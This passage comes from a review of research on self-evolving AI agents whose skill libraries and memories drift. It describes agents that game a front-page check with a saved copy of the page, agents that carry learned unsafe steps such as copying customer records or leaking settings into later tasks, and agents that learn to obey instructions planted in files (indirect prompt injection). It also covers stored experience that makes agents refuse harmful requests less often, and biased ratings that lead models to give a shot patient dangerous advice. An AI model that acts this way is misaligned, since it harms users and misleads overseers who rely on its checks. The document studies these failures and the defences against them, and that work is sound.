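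| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 | 68 |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 93 |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 | 52 |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 54 |

In the first row, the library adds 14.3 points (88.8 − 74.5). Rewording removes 10.2 of them (88.8 − 78.6), or about 71%, which is about 14 of the 140 test tasks. Across the table, the most harmful text change lowers the score by between 4.9 and 12.6 points, but the agents still do better than they would without a library.

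None of the 18 altered libraries beat the original by more than chance, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory only weakly, because 12 of the 18 had been made worse on purpose.

Joint training may also weaken what the model can do alone. In a separate test on ALFWorld, a SkillRL model solved 57.6% of tasks without its library, while a model trained without skills averaged 70.6% over its last five checks. The two tests used different numbers of tasks and different versions of the game, and the second model's score was falling sharply by the end. Fan and colleagues found the opposite with Evolving-RL. On kinds of ALFWorld task not seen in training, their model solved 81.1% without any skills, compared with 33.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had apparently learned procedures while practicing with skills and could still use those procedures when no skills were provided.

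### Why rewording can do so much damage

Because a skill's wording and meaning always appear together during training, the model can earn the same reward by understanding the instruction or by responding to particular phrases.

The paper includes a small mathematical model of this. A learner has to guess a yes-or-no answer from two noisy clues, one from a skill's meaning and one from its wording. Let a be the strength of the clue from meaning and b the strength of the clue from wording. With the original text, the best possible learner is right with probability

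N(√(a + b))

where N(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Rewording turns the second clue into pure noise, but the learner still gives it the same weight, so the probability falls to

N(a / √(a + b))

Keep a at 1 and let training make the wording more informative:

| Strength of wording, b | Correct with original text (%) | Correct after rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 |
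| 1 | 92 | 76 |
| 3 | 98 | 69 |

The learner gets better with the original text and worse with any other. This explains how performance and fragility can grow together, but not why rewording would do more damage than a wrong strategy. In this model, rewording turns the second clue into noise, while a wrong strategy reverses it, which always does more harm.

Rewording the skills led to the lowest score in three of the six rows, but the difference is clear only for ReSkill on ScienceWorld, a game about simple science experiments. In the two ALFWorld rows, rewording and the misleading strategy are about a point apart, and their order was reversed in another evaluation. The ScienceWorld result may depend on a few unlucky phrases, since that library has seven skills and the researchers tested one set of rewordings. With the same rewordings, an earlier version of the model dropped from 36.4% to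 2.7%, while misleading skills lowered it only to 32.3%.

A reworded library can also differ from the original in more places than a misleading one does. In SkillRL's libraries, rewording changed the main advice, the conditions for using it and the notes on past mistakes. The misleading version changed only the main advice, so the model could still recognize the rest. Rewording can also replace words that are commands in the game. In one SkillRL skill, the instruction to "take" a needed object became "grab". A person would read these as the same instruction, but the agent has to use "take" in ALFWorld.

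The reworded skills seem to have kept their meaning. The researchers had two language models compare all 190 reworded SkillRL and ReSkill skills with the originals, and both judged every pair equivalent. A person checked half of the pairs and agreed. The researchers didn't report this check for Evolving-RL or ARISE.

### The CODA audit

The researchers turned these tests into an audit called CODA, short for "co-evolution drift audit". It needs only the final model and library, not earlier versions from training. The audit starts with a gate:

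net benefit = success with the original library − success with no library

A pair qualifies only if its benefit is positive, which excludes a library so vague that rewriting it makes no difference. CODA then calculates three metrics.

The *consistency rate* is the share of tasks that have the same outcome before and after rewording. Unlike the success rate, it falls even when gains and regressions cancel out. Some outcomes change by chance, so CODA also compares two runs with the original library. For SkillRL on ALFWorld, 92.9% of outcomes agreed between those two runs, but only 87.0% agreed after rewording. A pair can pass only if its consistency rate is no more than two standard deviations below the rate for repeated runs.

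The *resistance rate* is the share of all tasks that the agent solves both with no library and with an incomplete or misleading one. SkillRL's model solved 74.5% of ALFWorld tasks alone and had a resistance rate of 71.2% with misleading skills, so it solved 3.3% of all tasks alone but failed them with misleading skills. CODA has no chance level for this metric, and 3.3% is less than the 7% of outcomes that changed between two runs with the original library. The pass mark is a separate requirement that the agent do at least as well with the incomplete or misleading library as with none.

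The *worst-case success rate* is the lowest average score under the three text changes. It has no pass mark, but developers can use it to compare agents on the same task. All six pairs passed the gate and the comparison with no library but failed on consistency.

CODA reports but doesn't score the effect of adding, removing or mixing skills, because a library of eight skills and one of a hundred can't undergo the same change. But these changes are ordinary in a deployed library, and they can lower performance more than rewriting does. They lowered ARISE's performance by 10.9 points, compared with 6.5 for the worst text change. ReSkill's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 59.4%, below its 62.0% with no library in the same evaluation. So the finding that a changed library is still better than none holds only for changes to the text.

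The evidence has other limits. One model wrote all the altered skills, and each combination of method and task had a single training run. The trained models had only four or seven billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether more training data or larger libraries would reduce the problem. They also changed every skill the agent received, whereas an update rule often edits only a few. Agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes typically run on general-purpose models not trained with the user's library, so these results don't apply to them directly.

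### Training on varied libraries

The paper proposes a remedy but doesn't test it. If a deployed agent will encounter many versions of its library, its average success rate is

J(θ, S*) − average loss on the other versions

Training with only S* improves the first term and ignores the second. A developer could instead train the model on a mixture of versions, so that it earns a high reward only if it does well with many of them. In the mathematical model, the learner then relies less on wording, so it loses less after a rewrite but does slightly worse with the original text.

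ReSkill and Evolving-RL already do something similar, since their models practice with competing versions of a library or skill. Fan and colleagues argue that this teaches a model to use good skills and withstand bad ones. In their tests, irrelevant skills did no harm, and the skills their model wrote raised an untrained model's success rate on ALFWorld from 45.5% to 60.4%. This shows that another model could use the skills, but not that the trained model could follow the same advice in different words. In the CODA results, Evolving-RL lost the smallest share of its library's benefit and ReSkill on ALFWorld lost the largest, so practice with competing versions is clearly not enough by itself. Those versions were compared on usefulness, and neither method deliberately gave the model the same instruction in several wordings.

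Variation can also teach a model to ignore its library. When Fan and colleagues trained their model only to use skills, not to write them, it learned from unreliable advice. It then solved 90.9% of tasks without skills and 90.4% with them. Such a model would do well on consistency but gain nothing from a repaired or improved skill, a problem that CODA's gate would catch.

There is some evidence that a model trained jointly with its library can benefit from new skills. He et al. froze a ReSkill model trained on ALFWorld and let only its library adapt to ScienceWorld. The model's performance improved quickly, while competing methods stayed near zero. Each library change had to pass a test with the frozen model, unlike GPT-4o's rewrites. Regression tests before each library update could provide similar protection after deployment.

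Useful training would probably have to vary the facts in a skill as well as its wording. For the "deploy to staging" page, a developer could rephrase the steps in some runs. In others, the developer could rename the database script on both the page and the practice server, so that a model would fail if it had memorized the old name or ignored the page.

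## How unsafe procedures are saved and repeated

A skill can work every time and still do damage by repeating a step that was acceptable only once. Suppose a manager asks the agent to deploy the web shop to the staging server and copy the live customer records there, so that the team can trace a fault in the checkout. The update rule adds the copying step to the "deploy to staging" page. A month later, a contractor asks for an ordinary deployment. The agent follows the page and copies the customer records to a server that the contractor can read. This is *carry-over harm*, in which a skill saved earlier causes harm on a later, harmless request. A filter that inspects requests would not catch it, because nothing is wrong with the contractor's request.

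### The three steps

An unsafe procedure is repeated only if the update rule writes it into a skill, that skill is retrieved for a later task, and the agent follows it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps gates and records each one separately, because a single harm rate can't show which step didn't happen.

The second and third steps correspond to the two terms of the effective policy. If library L already contains an unsafe skill, then for a harmless request x

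P(carry-over harm) = Σ_R q(R|x,L) π(harmful action|x,R)

where the sum runs only over the sets R that include an unsafe skill. With invented numbers, suppose retrieval returns the skill for half of all related tasks and the agent then follows the unsafe step 40% of the time. Each related task goes wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But the skill stays in the library, so over ten such tasks the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

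1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

if the tasks are independent. A test with only a few later tasks will therefore understate what the same skill can do over a long deployment.

### An experiment in which only the library survives

Mao and colleagues built 25 episodes, each with 21 tasks in seven blocks of three. The researchers planted harmful tasks in the first, third and fifth blocks, and the second, fourth and sixth contain related harmless work. The update rule revises the library after each of these six blocks. The last block is a new session with three harmless tasks and no further updates. Every task starts with an empty conversation in a new container (an isolated environment for running programs). When the task ends, the software discards all files, processes and chat history, so only the library carries over to the next task.

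The harmful tasks look like routine computer work with something unsafe attached, such as an automation that also sends private settings to an outside server. In eight episodes, the unsafe procedure has an innocent label like "monitoring", which later tasks use in its ordinary sense. In eight others, the harmful and harmless tasks call for the same kind of automation but differ in what data it may access or what permissions it has. The other nine involve a chain of steps that collects, processes and sends data, and the harmless tasks need only some of those steps. In each case, the update rule can lose the detail that separated safe from unsafe.

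The researchers tested Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with five published update methods each, and Hermes also with its own built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. The agent saved unsafe skills in all 21, retrieved one in the new session in 19, and did harm there in 15. A combination counts toward the 15 even if only one of its 75 new-session tasks ended in harm, as happened with the method SkillClaw on OpenClaw. On average across the 21 combinations, 13.1% of new-session tasks ended in harm. Language models judged the outcomes. A second judge model from a different company counted 14 combinations instead of 15, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 450 task records.

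The share of new-session tasks that were harmful depended on both the update method and the agent software. With EvoSkill, it was between 25.3% and 30.7% on every agent. With SkillsVote, it was 18.7% on Claude Code but 2.7% on OpenClaw. SkillOpt caused no harm on any agent, although some of the unsafe skills it wrote were very broadly worded.

The problem would not have been visible from success rates alone. Agents with a library completed more of the harmless learning tasks than the same agents without one in 15 combinations, but they also completed more of the harmful ones in 17. In one episode, Claude Code without a library wrote no files for a harmless set-up job. With a library, it finished the job but also transmitted private settings that the request had never mentioned.

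Retrieved skills that were rated unsafe don't account for all the harm. On Codex with EvoSkill, at least 25.3% of new-session tasks were harmful, but the agent retrieved a skill the judge had rated unsafe in only 13.3%. Since only the library carried over between tasks, it probably still caused most of the difference, perhaps through skills the judge had rated safe. A filter that blocks only skills rated unsafe would have missed those cases.

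#### The harmless control and the first exposure

To check that the planted tasks were responsible, Mao and colleagues replaced every harmful block with a harmless one and kept everything else the same, including the number of updates. Harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The agents completed about as many new-session tasks as they had after the harmful blocks (52.9% compared with 50.1%), so they had still learned something useful. Hermes's built-in method had the most remaining harm, at four tasks out of 75.

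A few harmful tasks were enough to raise harm in the new session. In another experiment with two of the combinations, the researchers stopped the learning after zero, three, six or nine harmful tasks and then ran the new session. Harm rose from 16.0% with no harmful tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The order of the blocks also mattered. When the harmful blocks came first, 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks ended in extra harm, compared with 19.8% when the harmful blocks came last, because more tasks followed the unsafe update. Mixing harmless and harmful tasks within one update made almost no difference.

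The harm rate rises sharply after the first exposure, but the rates themselves are hard to trust. Agents without a library did almost no harm in the main experiment, so the starting rate of 16.0% is surprising, and Mao and colleagues don't explain it. Claude Code with AutoSkill also went through the full sequence in both experiments, yet its harm rate was 16.0% in one and 34.7% in the other.

#### What the rates can't be used for

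The 13.1% doesn't estimate how often carry-over harm happens in ordinary use, because half of the learning tasks were harmful and an automated search had picked the three patterns for producing unsafe skills or turning a harmless task harmful. The feedback also favored harm. SkillsVote and SkillOpt treated completing a harmful goal as a success to learn from, and EvoSkill, which learns from failures, treated a refusal as a failure to correct. This is plausible, since a user who asks for something harmful may well complain when the agent refuses. But the feedback would have been very different if the update rule had recognized harmful requests.

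All the agents also ran on one base model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates may not apply to other models. In *HarnessSafe*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 328 test cases that follow an attacker's influence from its first entry, through saved skills, memories and files, to a later harmless request. They found that how well an agent contained the influence depended strongly on both its software and its model.

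### When every lesson is harmless

In the opening example, the manager had good reasons for the request, and the harm came from a condition that the page left out. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how such conditions are lost in OpenClaw. During learning, a simulated user asks the agent to read a file or message and carry out the task described in it, then thanks the agent. After 12 such conversations, the researchers freeze the library. The user then asks only for a report or summary of a new text, in which someone else has written an instruction. Obeying that instruction is a security failure known as indirect prompt injection.

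An agent running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B followed the unauthorized instruction in 4.7% of tests before learning skills and in 53.5% with its learned skills. The average rate rose for all four models tested, by between 14.0 and 48.8 percentage points. For one kind of task, GPT-OSS-120B received 17 skills. Seven contained explicit directions to carry out instructions found in a file, eight more showed this in their examples, and none required the user's permission.

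A further test with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, indicates that the update rule needed examples of when not to act. After the usual 12 conversations, the agent followed 35.8% of the unauthorized instructions. Adding 12 conversations in which it only read texts without instructions left the rate at 35.0%. When the added texts contained an instruction and the user approved of the agent leaving it alone, the rate fell to 5.8%. Permission had looked irrelevant because it was present in every earlier case.

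The wording of the skills also depended on chance. In one run with the same model and kind of task, the skills included a step to ask whether the user wanted the file created, and the agent followed none of 40 unauthorized instructions. When the skills encouraged execution, the agent also took actions that had never come up in learning. With seven such skills, it carried out seriously harmful instructions in 119 of 162 conversations, compared with one of 162 with an empty library.

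Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the harmless control in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. The new session in that control contained no attacker's text, so an agent that had become too ready to obey such text would have had none to obey.

#### Fewer refusals

Stored experience can also make an agent more willing to accept harmful requests. This differs from carry-over harm because the later request is itself harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a 2025 model. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and condensed its attempts into written strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

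| Strategies in the prompt | Refused (%) | Harmful code produced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 0.6 |
| Accumulated strategies | 54.4 | 20.6 |
| The same, with a note that they are only for reference | 66.9 | 13.1 |

Refusals fell by 45 points and successful harm rose by 20, so in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Adding the note in the last row, instructing the agent to decide independently based on the current situation, recovered only part of the loss.

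*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of change with seven other models. The agents collected workflows from harmless website or household tasks and then faced harmful requests on three benchmarks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons, which could not be due to chance, although any single difference could partly be. On one web benchmark, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

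Longer prompts can weaken a model's safeguards by themselves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with unrelated instructions of the same length. GPT-4o completed 51% of the harmful web requests with experience from ReasoningBank, the system of short written lessons, and 38% with the substitute text. As noted earlier, replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with meaningless characters hardly reduced success. The lessons may therefore influence whether an agent starts a task even if they do little to help it finish.

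Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the experience, which consists mostly of ways to complete tasks and rarely includes reasons to stop. When they added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks, it completed fewer harmful tasks but also refused more harmless ones. *TAME* (2026) likewise reports that agents became more capable and less trustworthy as their memories grew. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested nine models with misleading memories. Safety instructions in the prompt gave limited protection, and correcting the memories worked better.

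### Tools reused on a more sensitive task

Code skills raise a different problem, because a function that is good enough for the task it was written for can be unsafe for the next one. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second could cause damage if done carelessly, such as unpacking an archive that might write files outside the folder.

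The agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases across eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool itself had a weakness, and in another 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning the code before saving it could therefore have prevented only about half of the failures.

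In another of the researchers' examples, the agent used a tool to remove personal details from customer data. It gave the tool a fixed list of things to remove, such as names and phone numbers, and later used the same tool on medical records. The tool still removed only what was on the list, leaving ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient.

The 65.5% doesn't measure the effect of saving tools, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might often have made the same mistake. Also, a single language model judged all the cases. The models that wrote the code are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may write safer code, but more recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), agents wrote tools to detect security risks. Despite instructions to avoid ten common weaknesses,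 the agents often introduced them.

### SafeEvolve: checks at writing and at retrieval

Mao and colleagues designed SafeEvolve, a set of safeguards that can wrap any update rule. It intervenes when the agent writes a skill and again when a later task might use it.

When a skill is written, one call to a language model acts as a critic. It reads the new skill together with its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks unsafe passages. A second call deletes the marked passages or narrows a rule that is too general. This second call may not add anything, so it could delete the copying step from the "deploy to staging" page but could not insert a line about asking permission first. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. If two attempts fail, the original enters the library anyway, with the critic's findings attached.

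SafeEvolve ranks skills by estimated usefulness and risk when it retrieves them. If a task ends in harm, every skill the agent retrieved for that task gets a mark. SafeEvolve removes a skill from circulation after two marks, when its risk score reaches 0.6, or if its usefulness is low after at least two uses. The active library holds at most 32 skills.

The researchers tested this only on OpenClaw, with AutoSkill and EvoSkill as the update methods. The table averages the results over both methods, with 150 new-session tasks per row. "Usefulness only" is a control that manages the library in the same places but without safety information. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security add-ons for OpenClaw.

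| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill (%) | Harmful (%) | Harmless work completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 30.7 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| SecureClaw | 24.7 | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3 | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7 | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve without retirement | 17.3 | 5.3 | 60.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3 | 5.3 | 52.0 |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also lowered the agent's completion rate for harmless work by 12.7 points in the new session. Mao and colleagues state that usefulness stayed within 0.4 points, but they are referring to the learning phase, where completion was 58.4% without the safeguards and 58.0% with them.

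The variant SafeEvolve-UP is designed to keep more of each useful procedure. Its editing step must preserve the skill's structure and its harmless steps. Before an edited skill can replace the original, the system replays a small set of harmless tasks and checks that the agent still completes them. If a skill has a bad record, the system first lowers its ranking, then puts it in a reversible quarantine, and only then removes it permanently. With these changes, the agent recovered 11.3 of the 12.7 lost points, while harm rose slightly to 5.3%.

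Most of the lost usefulness seems to come from retiring skills. When skills were not retired and nothing else changed, the agent completed 60.7% of its harmless work at the same level of harm as SafeEvolve-UP. Retirement probably reduces usefulness partly because every retrieved skill is blamed for a harmful outcome, so a good skill can collect two marks just by being retrieved alongside a bad one. The benchmark also has a judge that reports which outcomes were harmful. A deployed agent would need another way to find out, and in the opening example, people might not notice the copied records for months.

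SafeEvolve compares less favorably with the other safeguards than its headline figures suggest. SecureClaw allowed harm in seven of 150 tasks and SafeEvolve in six, which is no real difference, and the agent completed far more harmless work with SecureClaw. Even the control with no safety information removed more than half of the harm. However, these figures are averages across update methods that gave different results. With EvoSkill, all three alternatives eliminated harm in the new session. With AutoSkill, harm was 14.7% without safeguards, 16.0% with the usefulness control, 9.3% with SecureClaw and 6.7% with SafeEvolve.

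SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is in the table's first column. With SecureClaw, the agent still retrieved an unsafe skill in about a quarter of the new-session tasks, although something else prevented most of the harm. Those skills could become dangerous again if the user moved the library to an agent without the add-on.

None of these tests shows whether an unsafe procedure returns once the agent resumes learning, because the new session has only three tasks and no updates. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on this question in general. They point out that a single success proves an attack works, while a repair has to hold wherever the saved procedure might reappear. For example, deleting the copying step from the "deploy to staging" page doesn't remove it from a "prepare a demo" page that the agent adapted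 from the first page.

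## Whether a skill library can change an agent's goals

The last step of the "deploy to staging" skill is to load the shop's front page and check that it works. Suppose a later release breaks the shop, and the agent passes this check by putting up a saved copy of the front page. The update rule adds this workaround to the skill, so the front page always loads after that, even when nobody can place a test order. An observer might say that the agent's goal has changed from getting the shop to work to getting the front page to load.

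The claim that a skill library changes an agent's goals could mean several things. The weakest version is that the agent gains new means to the same end, which is true of almost any useful skill. A stronger version is that a different end now best explains the agent's behavior. For example, its actions across many situations might fit "make the front page load" better than "make the shop work". A third version is that a skill states a new criterion of success, such as "the deployment is complete when the front page loads". This last version is about the library's text, so anyone can check it by opening the file.

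An agent's behavior can differ from what its skill library says. Agents often ignore what they have stored, so a new criterion in the library may have no effect. A skill that lists only steps and never mentions a purpose can still lead to behavior that serves the wrong purpose.

### Competent behavior toward the wrong end

Research on *goal misgeneralization* offers a way to decide when a different goal best explains an agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right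 had earned the same score in training as getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another of their games, the agent pursued a means as if it were an end. It earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

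*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained in other ways. Behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with a different one. The system need not represent the goal internally or want anything. Because the definition requires capability, the saved front page would not be evidence of a different goal if the agent could not repair the shop even when it tried.

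One of their examples is the closest to a skill library because it involves only text in the prompt and no training. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asks the user for the two unknown values in an expression such as j + o − 6, then evaluates it. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to answer once all values were known. This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Gopher is far weaker than current models, but the example shows that a few records of past work can shift a model's apparent goal without changing its weights.

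Another example has no separate training period, so it is more like a long deployment. An agent earns rewards for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent is still clumsy, chopping faster is always better, so its experience fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The two goals start to differ because the agent becomes more skilled. It then usually clears the whole forest and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns restraint.

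Behavior that fits one unintended goal usually fits others too. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports the interpretation that its goal was to go right.

The researchers also tested whether a goal explains an agent's behavior better than a fixed routine does. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable an observed path was if the agent was heading for some square and if it was following a fixed rule for moving. An agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 7%. The researchers note that this calculation quickly becomes intractable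 in larger environments, so nobody could run it on an office agent. The distinction still applies to skill libraries, because a code skill that executes the same lines every time is a fixed routine, even if it looks purposeful.

### How selection by success can favor a shortcut

A shortcut can take over a library even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the library has two skills for failed deployments. The intended method repairs the shop and passes the front-page check 70% of the time. The shortcut puts up the saved page and passes 90% of the time, but never repairs anything. In each round, retrieval picks each skill in proportion to its previous share times its score. If the shortcut's share is s, its next share is

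s′ = 0.9s / (0.9s + 0.7(1 − s))

The ratio of the two shares therefore grows by a factor of 9/7 per round. If the shortcut starts with a share of 1%, then after n rounds

s_n / (1 − s_n) = (1/99) × (9/7)^n

The shortcut passes half when (9/7)^n exceeds 99, which requires

n > ln 99 / ln (9/7) ≈ 18.3

so it happens in the 19th round.

| Round | Shortcut's share (%) | Deployments that pass the check (%) | Shops that work (%) |
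|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 69 |
| 10 | 11 | 72 | 62 |
| 19 | 54 | 81 | 32 |
| 30 | 95 | 89 | 4 |

The measured success rate rises throughout. A smaller advantage only slows the process. If the shortcut passed 75% of the time, it would need 67 rounds to reach half.

This calculation assumes that the shortcut is already in the library, that both skills compete for the same tasks, and that their scores stay constant. It also assumes that the system retrieves skills by past success, which many systems don't do. Voyager, for example, selects programs by their descriptions, so a high score would not make it retrieve the shortcut more often. Ratchet, the system from the *Library Drift* study, does use scores, but only to remove skills. It would give the shortcut 0.8 and the intended method 0.4, both well above its threshold for retirement, so it could remove the intended method only if the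 library reached its cap.

The most important assumption is that a saved page passes the check just as a repaired shop does. Suppose the developer also places a test order after a random fraction c of deployments and counts a broken shop as a failure. The shortcut's score is then 0.9(1 − c), which is below 0.7 if c is greater than 2/9 (about 22%). Testing a quarter of the deployments would reverse the trend, but the shortcut's share would take 127 rounds to fall from half to 1%, so a developer who finds the shortcut should delete it rather than wait.

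Selecting behavior by its success does not have to make an agent rigid. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million puzzle games, then rewarded them for good outcomes. The puzzles set prior knowledge against new evidence, and the best decision was known exactly. After the reward training, the models switched to a new approach more often when switching helped and less often when it did not. This experiment changed the models' weights, not a skill library, but it suggests that the danger of selecting by success comes from what the score fails to measure.

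### Shortcuts learned from ratings

Shao and colleagues tested whether stored experience can lead agents to take such shortcuts. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a memory containing six sample interactions, three successful and three failed, and the past success rate of every available action. It then had to answer a new request.

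In one medical case, the agent's memory listed a 99% success rate for reassuring patients and 1% for advising an emergency-room visit, because earlier patients had been angry about false alarms. When a user then wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest, water and steady breathing. In a customer-service case, a customer asked only what the exchange policy was, and the agent refunded their latest order because refunds had earned the best ratings.

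The researchers found no unsafe actions when the seven models ran without memory. When the models had memory, they acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases. The table gives the number of unsafe responses in one of three runs.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | All 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
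| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes activate a model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, told a user with a gunshot wound to call for help immediately, and explained that the poor ratings seemed to come from cases that were not emergencies. The finance results fit this explanation better than the medical results do, since the models gave unsafe responses in 50 of 70 medical cases, compared with 56 of 70 in sales.

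The researchers wrote all of these memories by hand, with extreme success rates, so the experiment shows how models respond to a badly biased memory, not how often agents produce one. The zero result without memory may also come partly from the published instructions, which have the judge decide whether earlier interactions led the agent to an inappropriate decision. With an empty memory, the answer is almost certain to be no.

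A smaller experiment let the memory build up by itself. A simulated customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B went through 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The change was more abrupt than the gradual takeover in the calculation, because a language model can turn one success into a general rule. But this is a single simulated history, and the feedback is unclear because the evaluator's instructions in the paper reward a representative for lying about a drone, which has nothing to do with refunds.

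It is debatable whether the memories gave these agents a different goal. The prompt itself defined an interaction as successful if the user's satisfaction score was 90 or higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called reaching that score its "primary directive". On this reading, the memory only supplied new ways to pursue a goal the prompt had already set, and the fault was goal misspecification, in which the stated objective does not capture what people intended. But the same prompt led to safe answers when the memory was empty, so the memory did affect whether the agents put the rating or the patient's safety first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have a badly specified goal and also generalize it badly, and both probably happened here.

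The note that memories are only for reference, which partly restored refusals in the researchers' coding experiment, reduced the average rate of unsafe responses here from 71.8% to 51.4%. It should have helped more if the models had simply mistaken old ratings for orders.

### A test from the study of habits

An agent that keeps running a skill may be pursuing the skill's result, or it may just be repeating the steps. Psychologists test the same question in animals with *outcome devaluation*. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual experiment. Rats learn to press a lever for food, some with moderate training and others with extensive training. The researchers then make the food unwanted for half of the rats, either by letting them eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. The other half undergo the same procedure with a different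 food. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but it no longer delivers food.

Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because rats that could taste it might stop pressing in response to the new experience, whether or not they had been pressing to get the food. *Investigating habits* explains the logic through an early experiment by Adams. An animal that acts to get an outcome should act less when the outcome loses its value, while a reflex-like habit should continue. Moderately trained animals do press less, but after extensive training they become insensitive to the change.

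In one theory, habits work much like the code skills in a skill library. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, a goal-directed process chooses among whole sequences of actions, and the actions in the chosen sequence then run in order without feedback from their individual results. The choice depends on the value of the whole sequence, not on the outcomes inside it. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested this theory with a two-stage decision task. If habits are sequences, a habitual choice in the first stage should lead to a habitual choice in the second, and they report evidence that it does.

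The experiment is easy to adapt to agents. Suppose a skill called "weekly report" collects figures, makes a PDF and sends it to the sales team. A developer can make the result unwanted by adding a message in which the sales team asks for no more PDFs, or make it useless, for example by having another program send the same report an hour earlier. The developer then gives the agent a task for which it would normally run the skill, such as "do the usual Monday work". The library stays frozen, and nobody comments on the result during the test.

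The comparison needs a control in which a different team cancels a different report, and it needs the same agent without the library. For each version of the agent, one calculates

sensitivity = P(sends report | other report canceled) − P(sends report | this report canceled)

In a hypothetical example, the agent with the library sends the report 90% of the time in the control and 80% after the cancellation, a sensitivity of 0.10. Without the library, it reads about the Monday work in the team's handbook and sends the report 60% of the time in the control and 5% after the cancellation, a sensitivity of 0.55. These results would mean the library made the agent much less responsive to what people want. The developer should also check that the agent has read the cancellation, since otherwise it may send the report only because it doesn't know about the change.

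In one variation, only an intermediate result is unwanted. If the skill saves customer names in a shared folder while producing the report, the developer can prohibit that without changing the request for the report. Comparing a code skill with a written one, whose steps the model can skip, would show how much of the rigidity comes from the skill's form.

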